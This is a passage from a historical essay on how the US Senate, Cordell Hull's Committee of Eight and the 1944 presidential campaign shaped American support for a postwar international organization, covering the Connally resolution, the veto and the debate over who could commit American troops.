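Connally brought the text to the Senate on 25 October as Senate Resolution 192. It had three short paragraphs. The first two called for complete victory and for cooperation with the Allies to secure a just peace. Under the third, the United States would act through its constitutional processes to "join with free and sovereign nations" in creating an "international authority with power to prevent aggression" and preserve peace.

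Critics objected to nearly every important word. Connally (1943), in *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States*, a reprint of his remarks in the debate, defended them one at a time:

- "Authority" was broader than "organization". It covered a new body but also existing ones, such as the World Court, the Pan American Union and even the League. Taft had just suggested making use of the League.
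- "Power" was deliberately general, since naming one kind might exclude the others. Connally included moral and intellectual power as well as armies and navies.
- "Sovereign" did not prevent binding commitments. A treaty restricted what a country could do while it lasted, but a country showed its sovereignty by choosing to make one.

Ball's group wanted the Senate to mention an organization and say that it would have military force. Connally accused Hatch and Hill of wanting to tell the president where to put his commas. He insisted that he had given up no principle, though he admitted he might have given up some wording. In his closing speech, he said the resolution had "the teeth of bayonets, if necessary", and of airplanes and navies.

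This was a generous reading. Connally had said the word "power" also covered courts and diplomacy, so a senator who opposed an international force could vote for it too and later say he had meant those. Connally was more straightforward that the Senate could not approve a treaty nobody had negotiated or bind a future Senate. It could only tell the president and the world what it thought.

### The paragraph from Moscow

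The Allies issued their statement first after all, on 30 October. According to the United Nations' *The Moscow Declaration on General Security*, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers and the Chinese ambassador in Moscow signed a joint declaration that recognized the need for a general international organization "at the earliest practicable date". The organization would be based on the "sovereign equality" of peace-loving states and open to all of them, whatever their size.

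The declaration removed the committee's reason to wait. Connally told the Senate on 1 November that the declaration was completely consistent with his resolution. He said that Secretary of State Cordell Hull had known the resolution's general terms before leaving for Moscow, where he represented the United States, and had received the draft there by cable. Connally urged Ball and his colleagues to stop repeating themselves so that the Senate could vote.

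The Senate could not vote on the original text, however, because Ball's group had been asking for the word "organization" and the administration had now used it in the Moscow agreement with three allies. On 3 November the committee proposed adding two paragraphs, the first of which copied the agreement's language on a general international organization almost word for word. This gave Ball's group the word it wanted, but without any mention of an international force. It also gave Republicans who had supported the Mackinac declaration a second use of the word "sovereign", in a phrase that the Soviet Union had also accepted.

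The second new paragraph was meant to reassure senators who feared that they were approving a treaty in advance. It said that any treaty made to carry out the resolution would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Connally thought this unnecessary, since the Constitution required it and the original text already mentioned "constitutional processes." But the House had used the same phrase in September, where it could also mean a vote of both chambers. The Senate's version left less room for that reading.

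The paragraph still left a gap, because it applied to "any treaty" without saying when an agreement had to be a treaty. On 9 November, six days after the committee proposed the paragraph, the United States joined the relief agency UNRRA by executive agreement. This did not violate the resolution, which was not about relief, but it showed how a president might avoid the two-thirds rule. Republicans tried to close the gap in their 1944 platform, quoted in *America at war! (1941–)*, by demanding two-thirds approval for "any treaty or agreement".

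The Senate adopted the revised resolution on 5 November by 85 to 5. The opponents were the Republicans Hiram Johnson of California, Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota and William Langer of North Dakota, and the Democrats Burton Wheeler of Montana and Robert Reynolds. Johnson had been one of the irreconcilables of 1919. La Follette did not vote but had himself recorded as opposed, although he had sat on the subcommittee that wrote the original text.

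### What the majority had agreed to

The Fulbright and Connally resolutions were separate measures, adopted more than six weeks apart, and neither chamber passed the other's text. Both were only statements of opinion. Boeckel listed them separately in December 1943, but some reference works treat them as one. American Foreign Relations, for example, describes a "Fulbright-Connally Resolution" that Congress passed on 21 September.

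| | B2H2 | Fulbright, as passed | Connally, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body to keep the peace | Organization of the United Nations | "Appropriate international machinery" | "International authority" and a general international organization |
| Means | United Nations military force | "Power adequate" to keep the peace | "Power to prevent aggression" |
| Timing | Talks during the war | None given | "Earliest practicable date" |
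| Sovereignty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Free and sovereign nations"; sovereign equality |
| American approval | Not mentioned | Constitutional processes | Constitutional processes, with two-thirds of senators for any treaty |
| Result | No vote in the full Senate | House, 360 to 29 | Senate, 85 to 5 |

Langer thought the resolution had won its majority by being vague. He said its supporters had recommended it because it could mean anything. This reminded him of salesmen in North Dakota who gave a farmer a drink and got him to sign for an expensive threshing machine. If the farmer noticed the fine print, they told him it didn't mean anything.

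Some senators who voted yes came close to agreeing with Langer. Fascinating Politics quotes David Walsh, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the Treaty of Versailles, as calling the resolution "an offer – not a commitment". Walsh said nobody could decide on the means of keeping peace until there was an organization to consider. Carl Hayden of Arizona, who had supported Roosevelt's foreign policy before the war, also stressed that the vote bound no senator to support any later treaty. Walsh might well have voted against a more definite text, but Hayden probably would not have, so his caution is weaker evidence for Langer's charge.

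The history of the three texts mostly supports Langer too. The text that proposed a standing military force never reached a vote, and the two that passed left it out. But vagueness does not fully explain the support. The Senate's text became more specific in its last days, when the committee added an organization open to all peace-loving states, and still only five senators voted against it. This is an imperfect test of whether vagueness mattered, because the committee reassured doubters about the two-thirds rule at the same time.

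The resolution's vague wording probably made its majority larger, but it is harder to say whether it needed that wording to reach the two-thirds required for a treaty. With 90 senators voting, two-thirds was 60, and the resolution received 25 more than that. It could have lost many senators like Walsh and still shown the Allies that a treaty was possible. Nobody counted how many would have withdrawn their support if the text had mentioned troops.

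Even so, the vote helped the administration. Walsh said that voting no would mean refusing any cooperation with other countries after the war and would misrepresent the American people. Opinion polls also suggested that the public favored cooperation. After November 1943, a senator who wanted to oppose a new organization would find it easier to attack particular provisions than the whole idea, and the administration could negotiate over provisions.

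The provision on armed force was still the most likely to cause trouble. Neither 1943 resolution settled whether Congress would have to approve each use of American troops, as Lodge had demanded. A senator could vote for Connally's text in November and later reject any charter that let an American delegate commit troops without Congress's approval.

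## Cordell Hull's consultations with eight senators, 1944

When Secretary of State Cordell Hull appeared before the Foreign Relations Committee in March 1944, he proposed that a small group of senators from both parties meet with him privately, according to Graham's *Republican Foreign Policy, 1939-1952* (1955). They would look for a position on the postwar organization that the administration could present to the Allies as the country's own.

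Tom Connally, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chose eight senators, who became known as the Committee of Eight. They first met in Hull's office on 25 April 1944. This was the first time that senators who had not taken part in the State Department's planning saw a draft plan for the organization, fourteen months before the Charter was signed.

### A secretary of state from Congress

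Hull had spent most of his career in Congress. He represented Tennessee in the House from 1907 to 1921, which included the fight over the League, and again from 1923 to 1931, and then served in the Senate until Roosevelt appointed him secretary of state in 1933, according to the Library of Congress' *Cordell Hull Papers* (2021). In *Masquerade Peace*, Campbell (1973) describes him as acutely aware of how badly Wilson had handled Congress, and regards the consultations as more Hull's project than Roosevelt's.

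This background probably helped, since Hull could talk to senators as a former colleague and knew why they disliked being handed finished texts. But it had not made him patient. Dean Acheson recalls in American Heritage's *Journey Into Our Times* that Hull took offense when Connally questioned him sharply about the UNRRA agreement in 1943, and stayed away from the later hearings. Hull had also chaired the Democratic National Committee in the early 1920s, which gave Republicans a reason to suspect his motives in a presidential election year.

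They would have been partly right. According to Campbell, Hull feared that Republicans would appeal to isolationist feeling in the campaign, although he did not stress this to them at first. He especially wanted Arthur Vandenberg, who had helped write the Mackinac declaration and was preparing the foreign policy section of the party's platform.

Hull was also under pressure to act publicly. Roosevelt said almost nothing about postwar plans in early 1944. In February Joseph Ball complained in a magazine article that no members of Congress had gone to the Allied conferences at Moscow and Tehran, and warned that leaving them out could endanger future treaties. Hull answered some of this criticism in a radio address on 9 April. He announced that plans for an organization were well advanced and that he would discuss them with senators of both parties.

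### How Connally chose the eight

Connally drew up the list, apparently with Vandenberg's advice. Republican senators did not vote on who would represent them.

| Senator | Party and state | On the 1943 subcommittee that wrote the Connally resolution | In the State Department's planning from 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Connally | Democrat, Texas | Yes, as chairman | Yes |
| Alben Barkley | Democrat, Kentucky | Yes | No |
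| Walter George | Democrat, Georgia | Yes | Yes |
| Guy Gillette | Democrat, Iowa | Yes | No |
| Arthur Vandenberg | Republican, Michigan | Yes | No |
| Warren Austin | Republican, Vermont | No | Yes |
| Wallace White | Republican, Maine | Yes | No |
| Robert La Follette Jr. | Progressive, Wisconsin | Yes | No |

The eight senators were the members of the 1943 subcommittee, except that Austin replaced the Democrat Elbert Thomas. This gave the Republicans three members instead of two and left the Democrats with four.

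Connally added Austin on his own initiative, although Austin ranked last among the Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee. Connally passed over the two most senior, Arthur Capper of Kansas and Hiram Johnson, who had been an irreconcilable opponent of the League of Nations. Graham concludes that the three Republicans Hull consulted were not representative of their party in the Senate. Even Vandenberg, who still called himself an "insulationist", had voted in that Congress much like its strongest Republican internationalists.

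La Follette was the exception to this friendly selection, since he was on record against the Connally resolution. The reporter Jay Hayden, in *Foreign policy to get test in Senate*, quoted Hull's request that the group secure "as great unanimity among the American people and Congress as possible". Including an opponent made the group a better test of whether such unanimity was possible.

The group resembled the one Walter Lippmann had proposed in 1943, and Connally had ignored seniority, as Lippmann would have wished. But nobody had asked the other 88 senators whether they trusted the group.

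Vandenberg consulted Robert Taft about Hull's group. Taft replied on 29 March that it mattered little if the group was only going to draw a blueprint for a new league, but that Vandenberg should set conditions if it was going to discuss foreign policy as a whole. Vandenberg then wrote to Connally that the group needed a clearly defined job and all the facts that foreign policy depended on. He wanted the invitation to come from the president. He also made clear that the Republican members would not speak for their colleagues or bind them, and could resign if the differences became irreconcilable.

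Roosevelt never issued the invitation, but Vandenberg joined anyway. Hull could therefore learn from the three Republicans what might pass, but he could not get them to promise Republican votes.

### The draft and the veto

At the first meeting Hull told the senators that the discussion was informal and committed them to nothing. He gave each of them a copy of the department's latest draft and asked for comments at the next meeting. The group's existence was public, but the draft was secret. On 6 May Taft told an audience that members of both parties were working with Hull on "a detailed covenant" (Taft 1944, *Address by Senator Taft on Post-War Peace*). The State Department had written the draft and the senators were commenting on it, though Taft's wording made it sound as if they were writing it.

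The draft had grown out of a plan that Hull sent Roosevelt in December 1943 and Roosevelt approved in February 1944. The State Department later printed the plan in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943). The plan provided for a general assembly of all members, an international court and a small executive council with permanent seats for the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The council could investigate disputes, impose settlements and use force against aggression, and its decisions would bind members. The planners assumed that the four powers would not go to war with each other, and that each would keep adequate forces and be willing to use them.

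Vandenberg had expected something more radical. In his diary, which his son later published, he called the draft "anything but a wild-eyed internationalist dream of a world state" and thought it was virtually a four-power alliance. Connally and several others were also relieved.

The veto had a lot to do with this. In December the planners had not decided how the council would vote on using force. Under one version, all four permanent members had to agree. Under another, three of the four were enough, and one variant bound even a country that had voted no. Under that variant, the United States could have been outvoted and still obliged to act.

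Hull let the senators understand that the United States would have a veto on every matter of substance, and did not present them with the alternative formulas his officials were still considering. Gillette asked whether the veto would let the four powers dominate the organization. Hull replied that the large nations would not join without it, and that "our Government would not remain there a day without retaining its veto power". The other senators backed him strongly.

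This exchange probably affected the plan more than any amendment the senators might have proposed. Hull evidently wanted the veto already, but now he had promised it to senators whose votes he needed. If his officials had later chosen a formula that let other countries outvote the United States, he would have had to explain the change to all eight.

The senators liked the veto less when they thought about the Soviet Union having one. Campbell, citing Hull's memoirs, reports that they asked whether Russia might use it to protect its own aggression. The December plan partly addressed this by not counting the vote of a country involved in the dispute, but the same rule would have applied to the United States.

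Hull mainly answered that the Allies had to stay together after victory. In his memorandum of the 25 April meeting, which Campbell quotes, he complained that "malcontents" were trying to drive Russia out of the movement with constant attacks over minor incidents. This may have been a good argument for patience with the Soviet Union, but it did not address what the organization could do if a permanent member became the aggressor.

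### Who would send American troops

Hull and his advisers expected the hardest questions at the second meeting, on 2 May, to concern American troops. The administration thought the president had to be able to commit forces without asking Congress each time, the opposite of what Lodge had demanded in 1919. The December plan came close to the administration's view. Members would supply the forces they had agreed on in advance or, if there was no agreement, whatever the council thought appropriate.

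The senators did not mention the subject that day, perhaps partly because the American delegate could veto any council decision to send American troops anywhere. The veto protected the United States against other countries, but it gave Congress no protection if a president told the delegate to vote yes.

The committee returned to the problem in late summer, just before and during the conference at Dumbarton Oaks, the Washington estate where the great powers drafted a plan for the organization. Graham, who relies on Vandenberg's published papers, describes it as the main question still dividing the group. Vandenberg would not let an American representative commit the country to war without Congress. The conference did not settle the matter. In July 1945, senators were still discussing how to approve the agreements on troops, according to President Harry Truman's message in the Congressional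 Record (1945).

Hull had reason to be pleased with the meeting of 2 May, but the senators' silence did not mean they agreed. They had seen the draft for only a week.

### Vandenberg's "blank check"

Vandenberg raised one serious objection on 2 May, with La Follette's support. The new organization would have to defend whatever borders and governments existed after the war, and nobody yet knew what those would be. He worried about Soviet claims to Poland and the Baltic states and about Churchill's determination to keep the British Empire intact.

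He put the argument in a letter to Hull the next day, writing that the United States could not finally agree to join until it knew the final terms of the peace. "Otherwise we would be signing the most colossal 'blank check' in history." If the peace was unjust, Americans would have promised in advance to enforce it. Campbell reports that a number of other senators agreed.

Hull thought waiting was the greater risk. He argued that an organization set up quickly would help produce a good peace and would hold the Allies together in the difficult period after victory.

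Both men were arguing from the experience of 1919. Vandenberg wanted the peace terms settled first, as Lodge's round robin had, while the administration wanted to avoid Wilson's delay. Vandenberg was right that the organization could not repair a bad settlement. But under his condition, any border dispute could have delayed the organization, and he offered no answer to this. He admitted in the letter that the outcome was "in the lap of the event".

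Vandenberg also had political reasons for his position. Michigan had many voters of Polish and other eastern European origin, and he strongly opposed a fourth term for Roosevelt. These reasons help explain why he would not drop the objection in May 1944, but it could still be sincere, since Republican senators had raised it 25 years earlier for other reasons.

But he was willing to separate planning from membership, and he readily agreed that Hull should continue with the draft and discuss it with Britain, Russia and China.

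### From endorsement to permission

Hull hoped to get a written endorsement from all eight senators that he could publish and show to Churchill and Stalin. For several weeks he and Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, tried to find wording that the senators would sign.

The White House made Hull's task more difficult. On 13 and 20 May the Saturday Evening Post published two articles by Forrest Davis, based on interviews with Roosevelt, about the Tehran conference and the president's "great design" for peace. Davis reported that Roosevelt preferred to rely on the great powers acting together and did not want a large organization with its own police force. The articles strengthened Vandenberg's suspicion that Roosevelt had made secret commitments to Stalin. Long told Hull that the senators were "shying away like a horse from a snake".

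The articles may have led some of the other senators not to sign, but they probably do not explain Vandenberg's refusal, because he had written his "blank check" letter ten days before the first article appeared. According to Graham, Vandenberg also refused because he thought the plan needed more study and because he would not commit, even indirectly, a Republican president who might be elected in November.

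Hull gave up on the letter and settled for the senators' oral approval to begin negotiations. At another meeting on 29 May, he showed them a statement he planned to release that day in his own name, and they did not object.

*Peace and Security After War*, in Papers Past, reprints Hull's carefully worded statement nearly in full. Hull called the discussions "frank and fruitful" and said he was "definitely encouraged". He was ready to begin informal talks with Britain, Russia and China, and then with the other Allies. He said he had the president's approval to proceed, but he did not claim that the senators had approved the plan. He described the meetings as only a "first phase" and promised to remain open to talks with both parties.

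The next day Hull invited the British, Soviet and Chinese ambassadors to begin talks in Washington, according to the Evening Post's *Arranging of Date* (1944). Some readers took his statement as proof of more agreement than he had. An editorial of 1 June, Papers Past's *Organisation For Security* (1944), welcomed it as the success of a new procedure in making foreign policy. The procedure was new, but the claim that it had succeeded came from Hull himself. His statement and Vandenberg's letter are consistent only if the senators agreed to negotiations and nothing more.

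### The House

Hull also spoke to members of the House in those months, with less success. In March, twenty-four first-term Republicans had complained in an open letter that the administration was telling the public nothing about foreign policy. Hull met them off the record at their request. United Press' *GOP attacks foreign policy* (1944) reports that they left unconvinced and seemed ready to make the administration's "do-nothing" attitude a campaign issue. Hull complained that their accounts of the discussion were "garbled and inaccurate in important respects", according to United Press' *Hull claims comment garbled* (1944), but the State Department would not publish a correct version.

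The meeting was unlikely to stay private with 24 people in the room, and they had heard only an outline of policy. The eight senators had a draft to study and a second meeting at which to criticize it, so they had some reason to keep the consultations private.

Hull also talked to House leaders. In April he told his under secretary, Edward Stettinius, that he had begun conversations with leaders of both chambers. At the start of June, The Spectator's *America's Approach to the Problem* (1944) reported that he planned more talks with both parties in each chamber.

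### What the consultations changed

The most immediate effect of the consultations was to delay formal talks among the four powers. While the senators were studying the draft, Stettinius was in London, partly to persuade Churchill to give up his idea of basing the organization on regional councils. Stettinius wanted the talks to begin in late May. Hull refused, according to Campbell, because members of Congress might think the department was using commitments to the British to pressure them. When Churchill suggested on 28 April that the talks could start in June, Stettinius had to say he did not know when the United States would be ready.

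This delay did little harm, because the Soviet government did not accept the American invitation until July and the conference did not open until 21 August. If Hull had gone ahead in May, he would have told Congress that its advice was welcome while negotiating without it.

Regional councils caused less trouble with the senators than with Churchill, but some senators liked the idea of dividing the work by region. United Press' *Connally suggests 'Big 4' keep peace in own spheres* (1944) reports that Connally suggested during the campaign that the four powers use their forces in separate "spheres of responsibility" at the organization's direction. Roosevelt, like Connally, ruled out an international police force. When he published an outline of the plan on 15 June, he assured Americans that "we are not thinking of a superstate with its own police forces". Campbell reads this as an attempt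 to reassure nationalists, who included some of the senators Hull had just consulted, but Roosevelt had held similar views in March.

The outline was short and vague. Dominion's *American Plan* (1944) had reported in May that the State Department wanted it that way, because Hull believed Wilson's plan had failed in the Senate partly by being too specific. A vague public outline gave opponents less to attack. In private, however, Hull had shown the senators a more specific text, which reassured Vandenberg about American sovereignty.

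Graham gives the Committee of Eight part of the credit for keeping the Dumbarton Oaks negotiations out of party quarrels, along with Hull's talks with John Foster Dulles, the Republican candidate's adviser. Acheson gives the committee more credit. He heard Vandenberg say that working with Hull and the committee was the main reason he changed his mind about foreign commitments. This is a friend's recollection, and Vandenberg's votes had begun to change before the committee met, but it fits Vandenberg's diary, where he is obviously relieved by the draft.

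Vandenberg did not withdraw his condition about the peace terms. After Roosevelt published the outline in June, he told reporters that "even a good league cannot cure a bad peace". On 1 September a newspaper report in Papers Past, citing the New York Times, described a recent meeting at which eight senators had voted against creating an organization before the peace settlement. These may or may not have been Hull's eight, but four months of consultation had not removed the objection. The Senate nevertheless voted on the Charter in July 1945, when there was no peace treaty with Germany and the war with Japan was still going on.

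## Postwar organization in the 1944 election campaign

The 1944 presidential election could easily have made the postwar organization a partisan issue. Roosevelt was running for a fourth term against Thomas Dewey, and the Dumbarton Oaks conference opened eleven weeks before the vote. If Dewey had campaigned against the plan, Republican senators would have had to contradict their nominee to vote for the resulting treaty, and they had enough seats to defeat it even if he lost.

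### Dewey's attack on the four powers

On 16 August, five days before the conference, Dewey said he was deeply disturbed by reports about it. He thought the plan would subject other countries "permanently to the coercive power of the four nations holding this conference". United Press' *Dewey attacks Big Four's 'power politics' plans* (1944) quotes him calling such an arrangement "the rankest form of imperialism".

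This was a change for Dewey, who had favored an alliance of the same four powers a year earlier. His argument attacked the great-power veto, the part of the draft that had most reassured Hull's eight senators. But it was not isolationist, since many internationalists also wanted more rights for small countries.

According to Campbell, the Republican writer Raymond Buell advised Dewey's camp to use the argument to win ethnic voters, especially Polish Americans, from Roosevelt. Edward Stettinius, the under secretary of state, complained that Dewey was "blowing our security conference all to pieces". A correspondent in Moscow wrote in The Nation's *Moscow Looks at Dumbarton Oaks* that people there thought Dewey was playing politics with the fate of the world.

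Hull replied the next day that Dewey's fears were "utterly and completely unfounded". He also offered to meet Dewey, or anyone else who would come in a nonpartisan spirit, according to Dominion's *World Coercion* (1944). Dewey accepted and sent his foreign policy adviser, John Foster Dulles. Dulles was a Wall Street lawyer and prominent Presbyterian layman who later advised the American delegation at San Francisco.

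### The Hull–Dulles talks

Hull feared a repeat of the 1920 election, when the League had hurt the Democrats. On 20 August he and his officials agreed that if Dewey promised to keep the conference out of the campaign, Hull would give him the tentative American plan and try to change it in response to Dewey's criticisms.

Hull wanted the subject to be "nonpartisan", which meant that neither party should use it to win votes. Dewey, in his telegram accepting the meeting, quoted in United Press' *Dewey adviser to meet Hull* (1944), asked for a "wholly bipartisan" result, in which the Republicans could expect a part in the decisions and some of the credit. Hull mainly wanted the Republicans to keep silent on the subject, and they wanted information and influence in return.

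Dulles prepared by consulting other Republicans. Associated Press' *Willkie backs conference* reports that Wendell Willkie urged him to rally the party behind the talks. On the morning of 23 August, Dulles met Warren Austin and Arthur Vandenberg, both members of the Committee of Eight. He told reporters that he did not know what was in the current plan and that cooperating would be hard "without definite information". He also said that Republican cooperation should not rule out "free public discussion" during the campaign (Associated Press, *Hull, Dulles meet today*, 1944).

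Dulles met Hull that afternoon, and the talks lasted until 25 August. Hull tried to get a firm promise to leave the organization out of the campaign entirely, but after two days of stalemate they agreed that it would not be a partisan matter. Hull gave Dulles the American plan and promised to keep Dewey informed about the conference.

Hull and Dulles still disagreed about what their agreement meant. Hull suggested in his closing statement that the subject was now outside party debate, but Dulles quickly told reporters that thorough discussion could continue. Republicans could therefore still attack Roosevelt for secrecy, his handling of Poland and bypassing his own State Department, while Democrats could attack the Republicans' isolationist voting records. Neither party was supposed to campaign against the organization itself.

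Individual senators had made no such promise. Three days after Dulles returned to New York, Styles Bridges, a New Hampshire Republican, condemned the American plan as great-power domination and attacked the secrecy of the conference. *Dewey, Hull agree on 'waging peace'* (1944), published in the Pittsburgh Press in September, therefore exaggerated when it reported that Dewey had accepted the plans as above party politics and that the country would now be united in pursuing peace.

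The agreement gave the Republicans a real part in the preparations. A Republican diplomat, Hugh Wilson, followed the conference for Dewey so discreetly that only Hull and one of his assistants knew. Dewey also received the proposals before publication. Dulles suggested strengthening the organization by removing the clause that barred it from intervening in members' domestic affairs. Dewey endorsed the proposals soon after they came out in October.

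Dewey then claimed some of the credit. In a speech on 18 October, he said the proposals were in essence almost what he had recommended earlier (Dewey 1944, *Address by New York Governor Thomas E. Dewey*). Breckinridge Long complained to Hull that Republicans were making Dewey look like the driving force behind the plan. This irritated Democrats, but it was much better for the treaty than the August attack, because a candidate who claimed the plan as partly his own could hardly ask senators to reject it.

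Connally had predicted a finished treaty by the autumn, and Stettinius urged Roosevelt to call the full conference quickly, but Roosevelt decided to wait until after the election. Campbell thinks the United States lost the diplomatic initiative by waiting, but the delay also helped, because neither party had a final text to attack during the campaign.

### Senator Ball's question

The truce kept the candidates from fighting over the organization, but it also made it easy to avoid the hardest question about it. Time reported that Joseph Ball and Robert La Follette Jr., senators who agreed on almost nothing in foreign policy, both wanted clearer answers. La Follette, a prewar isolationist, accused the candidates of "a conspiracy of silence".

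Ball, one of the four sponsors of B2H2, had seconded Dewey's nomination at the Republican convention. At the end of September he refused to campaign for him. In The Pittsburgh Press' *Ball refuses to back Dewey* (1944), he said he was not convinced that Dewey believed in an effective foreign policy strongly enough to fight for it. Ball then put three questions to both candidates, which The Pittsburgh Press' *Republican Ball backs Roosevelt* (1944) prints in full:

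- Would they support forming the organization as early as possible, with the United States joining before the final peace settlements?
- Would they oppose reservations that weakened its power to keep the peace and stop aggression?
- Should the American delegate's vote commit an agreed quota of troops, or should the delegate need the approval of Congress each time?

The first question targeted the position Vandenberg had taken in his "blank check" letter. The second and third concerned the Lodge reservations of 1919, and the third was the hardest to answer.

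In his 18 October speech, Dewey said that work on the organization should not wait for victory, and he opposed reservations that would "nullify" its power. He did not answer the third question, about the delegate's powers. Dulles's letters, which Campbell cites, show that Dulles himself was undecided about those powers, which may explain Dewey's caution. Dewey spent much of the speech attacking Roosevelt's "personal secret diplomacy", including his private dealings with Stalin over Poland. He left Hull out of the attack and praised Hull's work with both parties.

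Roosevelt was in a better position to answer, because he very likely knew which answer Ball wanted. He had invited Ball to the White House through his adviser Harry Hopkins, and the two spent an hour together on 15 October. Ball said he would gladly have accepted an invitation from Dewey too, but never received one.

Roosevelt spoke at a dinner of the Foreign Policy Association in New York on 21 October 1944. In *Address by President Roosevelt Before the Foreign Policy Association* (Roosevelt, 1944), he compared the proposed postwar organization to a policeman who sees a burglar break into a house. The policeman would not be much use if he had to call a town meeting to get a warrant first. Roosevelt argued that the American delegate must therefore be "endowed in advance by the people themselves", through Congress, with authority to act. Time's *Dinner at the Waldorf* noted that neither candidate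 had gone this far before.

Roosevelt said Congress would give its authority before any crisis, but he did not say how many troops that authority would cover or whether Congress would give it by treaty or by ordinary law.

Ball endorsed Roosevelt on 23 October. He complained that Dewey had worded his commitments so that both isolationists and internationalists could find comfort in them. John Bricker, the Republican candidate for vice president, called the endorsement a "grievous mistake". Ball remained a Republican and planned to run for reelection as one in 1948.

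Dewey replied the next day in Minneapolis, in Ball's home state, without mentioning Ball. According to The Pittsburgh Press' *Dewey* (1944), he now said that the delegate must not have to return to Congress "every time he had to make a decision". He added that only Congress could set the size of the force and the delegate's discretion in using it, and that he expected Congress to grant enough power for swift action.

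By this point the candidates differed little. Both wanted Congress to give its authority in advance rather than vote separately on each crisis. Dewey put more stress on Congress's power to set limits, but Roosevelt's speech did not deny that power. Dewey's answer came three days after Roosevelt's, and Ball had already said that would be too late to change his mind.

Neither answer bound the Senate. In a poll taken for the State Department the week before the Dumbarton Oaks proposals came out, the public was about evenly split on whether the delegate should be able to commit troops without prior approval from Congress.

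### Whether Roosevelt broke the truce

In the same speech, Roosevelt warned that a Republican victory would give power to isolationists. He named Senators Hiram Johnson and Gerald Nye and Representatives Joseph Martin and Hamilton Fish, who stood to gain important positions if their party won control of Congress. He also listed major defense measures that most Republicans in Congress had opposed before Pearl Harbor.

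Campbell concludes that Roosevelt, not Dewey, broke the spirit of the August agreement. This is partly fair, since Roosevelt turned an unsettled detail of the plan into a reason to vote for him. But Ball had publicly asked both candidates about it, and Dewey could have answered first. Dewey had also spent much of his speech three days earlier attacking Roosevelt's diplomacy, as the agreement allowed.

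In 1948, Truman went further and denied that the country had been united on foreign policy during the 1944 campaign. He was running against Dewey at the time, which gave him a motive to say so. The 1944 candidates did fight over foreign policy, but by late October both supported the postwar organization and the proposals for it. Their shared support mattered more than the civility of the campaign because the treaty would need Republican votes.

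Roosevelt won 432 electoral votes to Dewey's 99, with between 53 and 54 percent of the popular vote. Ball's endorsement probably helped him with internationalists, and the New York Times endorsed him after opposing him in 1940. No one can say how many votes either endorsement won him.

### The isolationists who lost

Newspapers and magazines treated the election as a rejection of isolationism, and several well-known isolationists did lose:

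- Gerald Nye, who had led the Senate's investigation of arms makers in the 1930s, lost his North Dakota seat.
- Bennett Clark of Missouri lost the Democratic primary.
- Rufus Holman of Oregon lost the Republican primary to Wayne Morse, an internationalist.
- Hamilton Fish of New York lost his seat in the House.

Foreign policy was only part of the reason Nye, Fish and Clark lost. Nye faced a Democrat and a Republican running as an independent, who split the vote against him, and the Democrat won with less than half of the total vote. Fish ran in a district that the state legislature had redrawn. Clark had opposed Roosevelt on domestic questions as well as foreign ones.

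Campbell cites Morse, J. William Fulbright and Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts as evidence of a shift toward internationalism. All three were internationalists, but only Morse had defeated an isolationist senator. Fulbright took his seat from Hattie Caraway, a fellow Democrat who had generally supported Roosevelt's foreign policy. Saltonstall won a seat that Lodge's grandson, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., had given up to serve in the army.

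Other results don't fit the pattern. Guy Gillette of Iowa lost although he had served on the Committee of Eight, and Robert Taft narrowly kept his seat in Ohio. None of the five senators who had voted against the Connally resolution faced the voters in 1944. Four were not up for election until 1946, and the fifth, Robert Reynolds, did not run again. Republicans still held more than a third of the seats, so the administration needed their support as much as before.

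### The campaign for the Dumbarton Oaks proposals

While the candidates argued, the State Department ran its own campaign for public support. Stettinius had created an Office of Public Information in January 1944 to work with private groups interested in foreign affairs. After the department published the proposals in October, he took charge of promoting them, with help from John Dickey, the head of its public liaison division.

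On 16 October, Stettinius met representatives of 95 private organizations, including religious, farm, labor and educational groups. The American Legion and the Daughters of the American Revolution, two patriotic societies that later supported the Charter, were also represented. By 4 November, State Department experts had taken part in eleven information meetings, and the department was printing thousands of pamphlets. An official of Americans United for World Organization, a group founded that summer, found it almost revolutionary for the department to discuss policy with the public.

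The private groups judged the proposals independently of the department. The League of Nations Association endorsed them the day after they appeared, and the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace did so after several weeks. But Americans United called them only "a first long step", and in late December the Non-Partisan Council accepted them only as a basis for discussion. Many internationalists thought the plan gave the great powers too much control. They also feared repeating 1919, when disappointed liberals had abandoned Wilson.

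In the poll taken before the proposals came out, 90 percent of respondents already favored American membership in an organization, so the campaign did not create that support. Sixty-three percent favored joining even if the peace terms were not fully satisfactory, which was a problem for Vandenberg's argument. But 71 percent opposed letting a great power veto action when it was itself accused of aggression, so the department had more work to do on the details than on the principle of membership.

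These details best support the complaint that officials were selling a policy. Campbell himself uses the word "sell" and describes a department that promoted the plan while the Allies were drifting apart. At the October meeting, Stettinius called the proposals tentative and asked for wide discussion, but he also spoke of the powers' "broad harmony of purpose". He did not mention that in August the Soviet ambassador had asked for separate membership for all sixteen Soviet republics. Roosevelt feared the request could ruin public support, and Stettinius kept the records of it in his safe.

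This secrecy made diplomatic sense because the negotiations were unfinished, but it meant the groups were judging the plan without knowing about one of its most serious disputes. It also gave some support to the Republican complaint about secret diplomacy. When Dewey accepted the nomination in June, he had warned that no peace organization would last if a government got it through "by stealth or trickery".

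Public confidence fell that winter as Americans learned more about British and Soviet actions in Europe. Campbell thinks the secrecy issue had already made people more suspicious. The publicity campaign could explain the proposals but could not make the Allies behave in the way the proposals depended on.

Dulles kept working with the administration after Dewey's defeat. In December he visited Stettinius, who had succeeded Hull after Hull resigned because of illness. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Pasvolsky, 1944) records that Dulles again said he generally agreed with the proposals. They discussed a compromise on the veto, under which a great power involved in a dispute could not vote on peaceful ways to settle it but could still block the use of force. Dulles liked the idea and had described it that morning to Vandenberg, who "appeared to be horrified".

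## Arthur Vandenberg's change of position, 1939 to 1945

On 10 January 1945, a few weeks after Dulles found him horrified by the veto compromise, Arthur Vandenberg gave the most famous speech of his career. He told the Senate that no country could keep itself safe alone any longer, and proposed that the major Allies immediately sign a treaty to keep Germany and Japan disarmed. He had been moving toward this position for at least a year and a half, though many accounts treat the speech as the day an isolationist changed his mind. The speech did contain offers he had not made before.

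### Why his vote carried others

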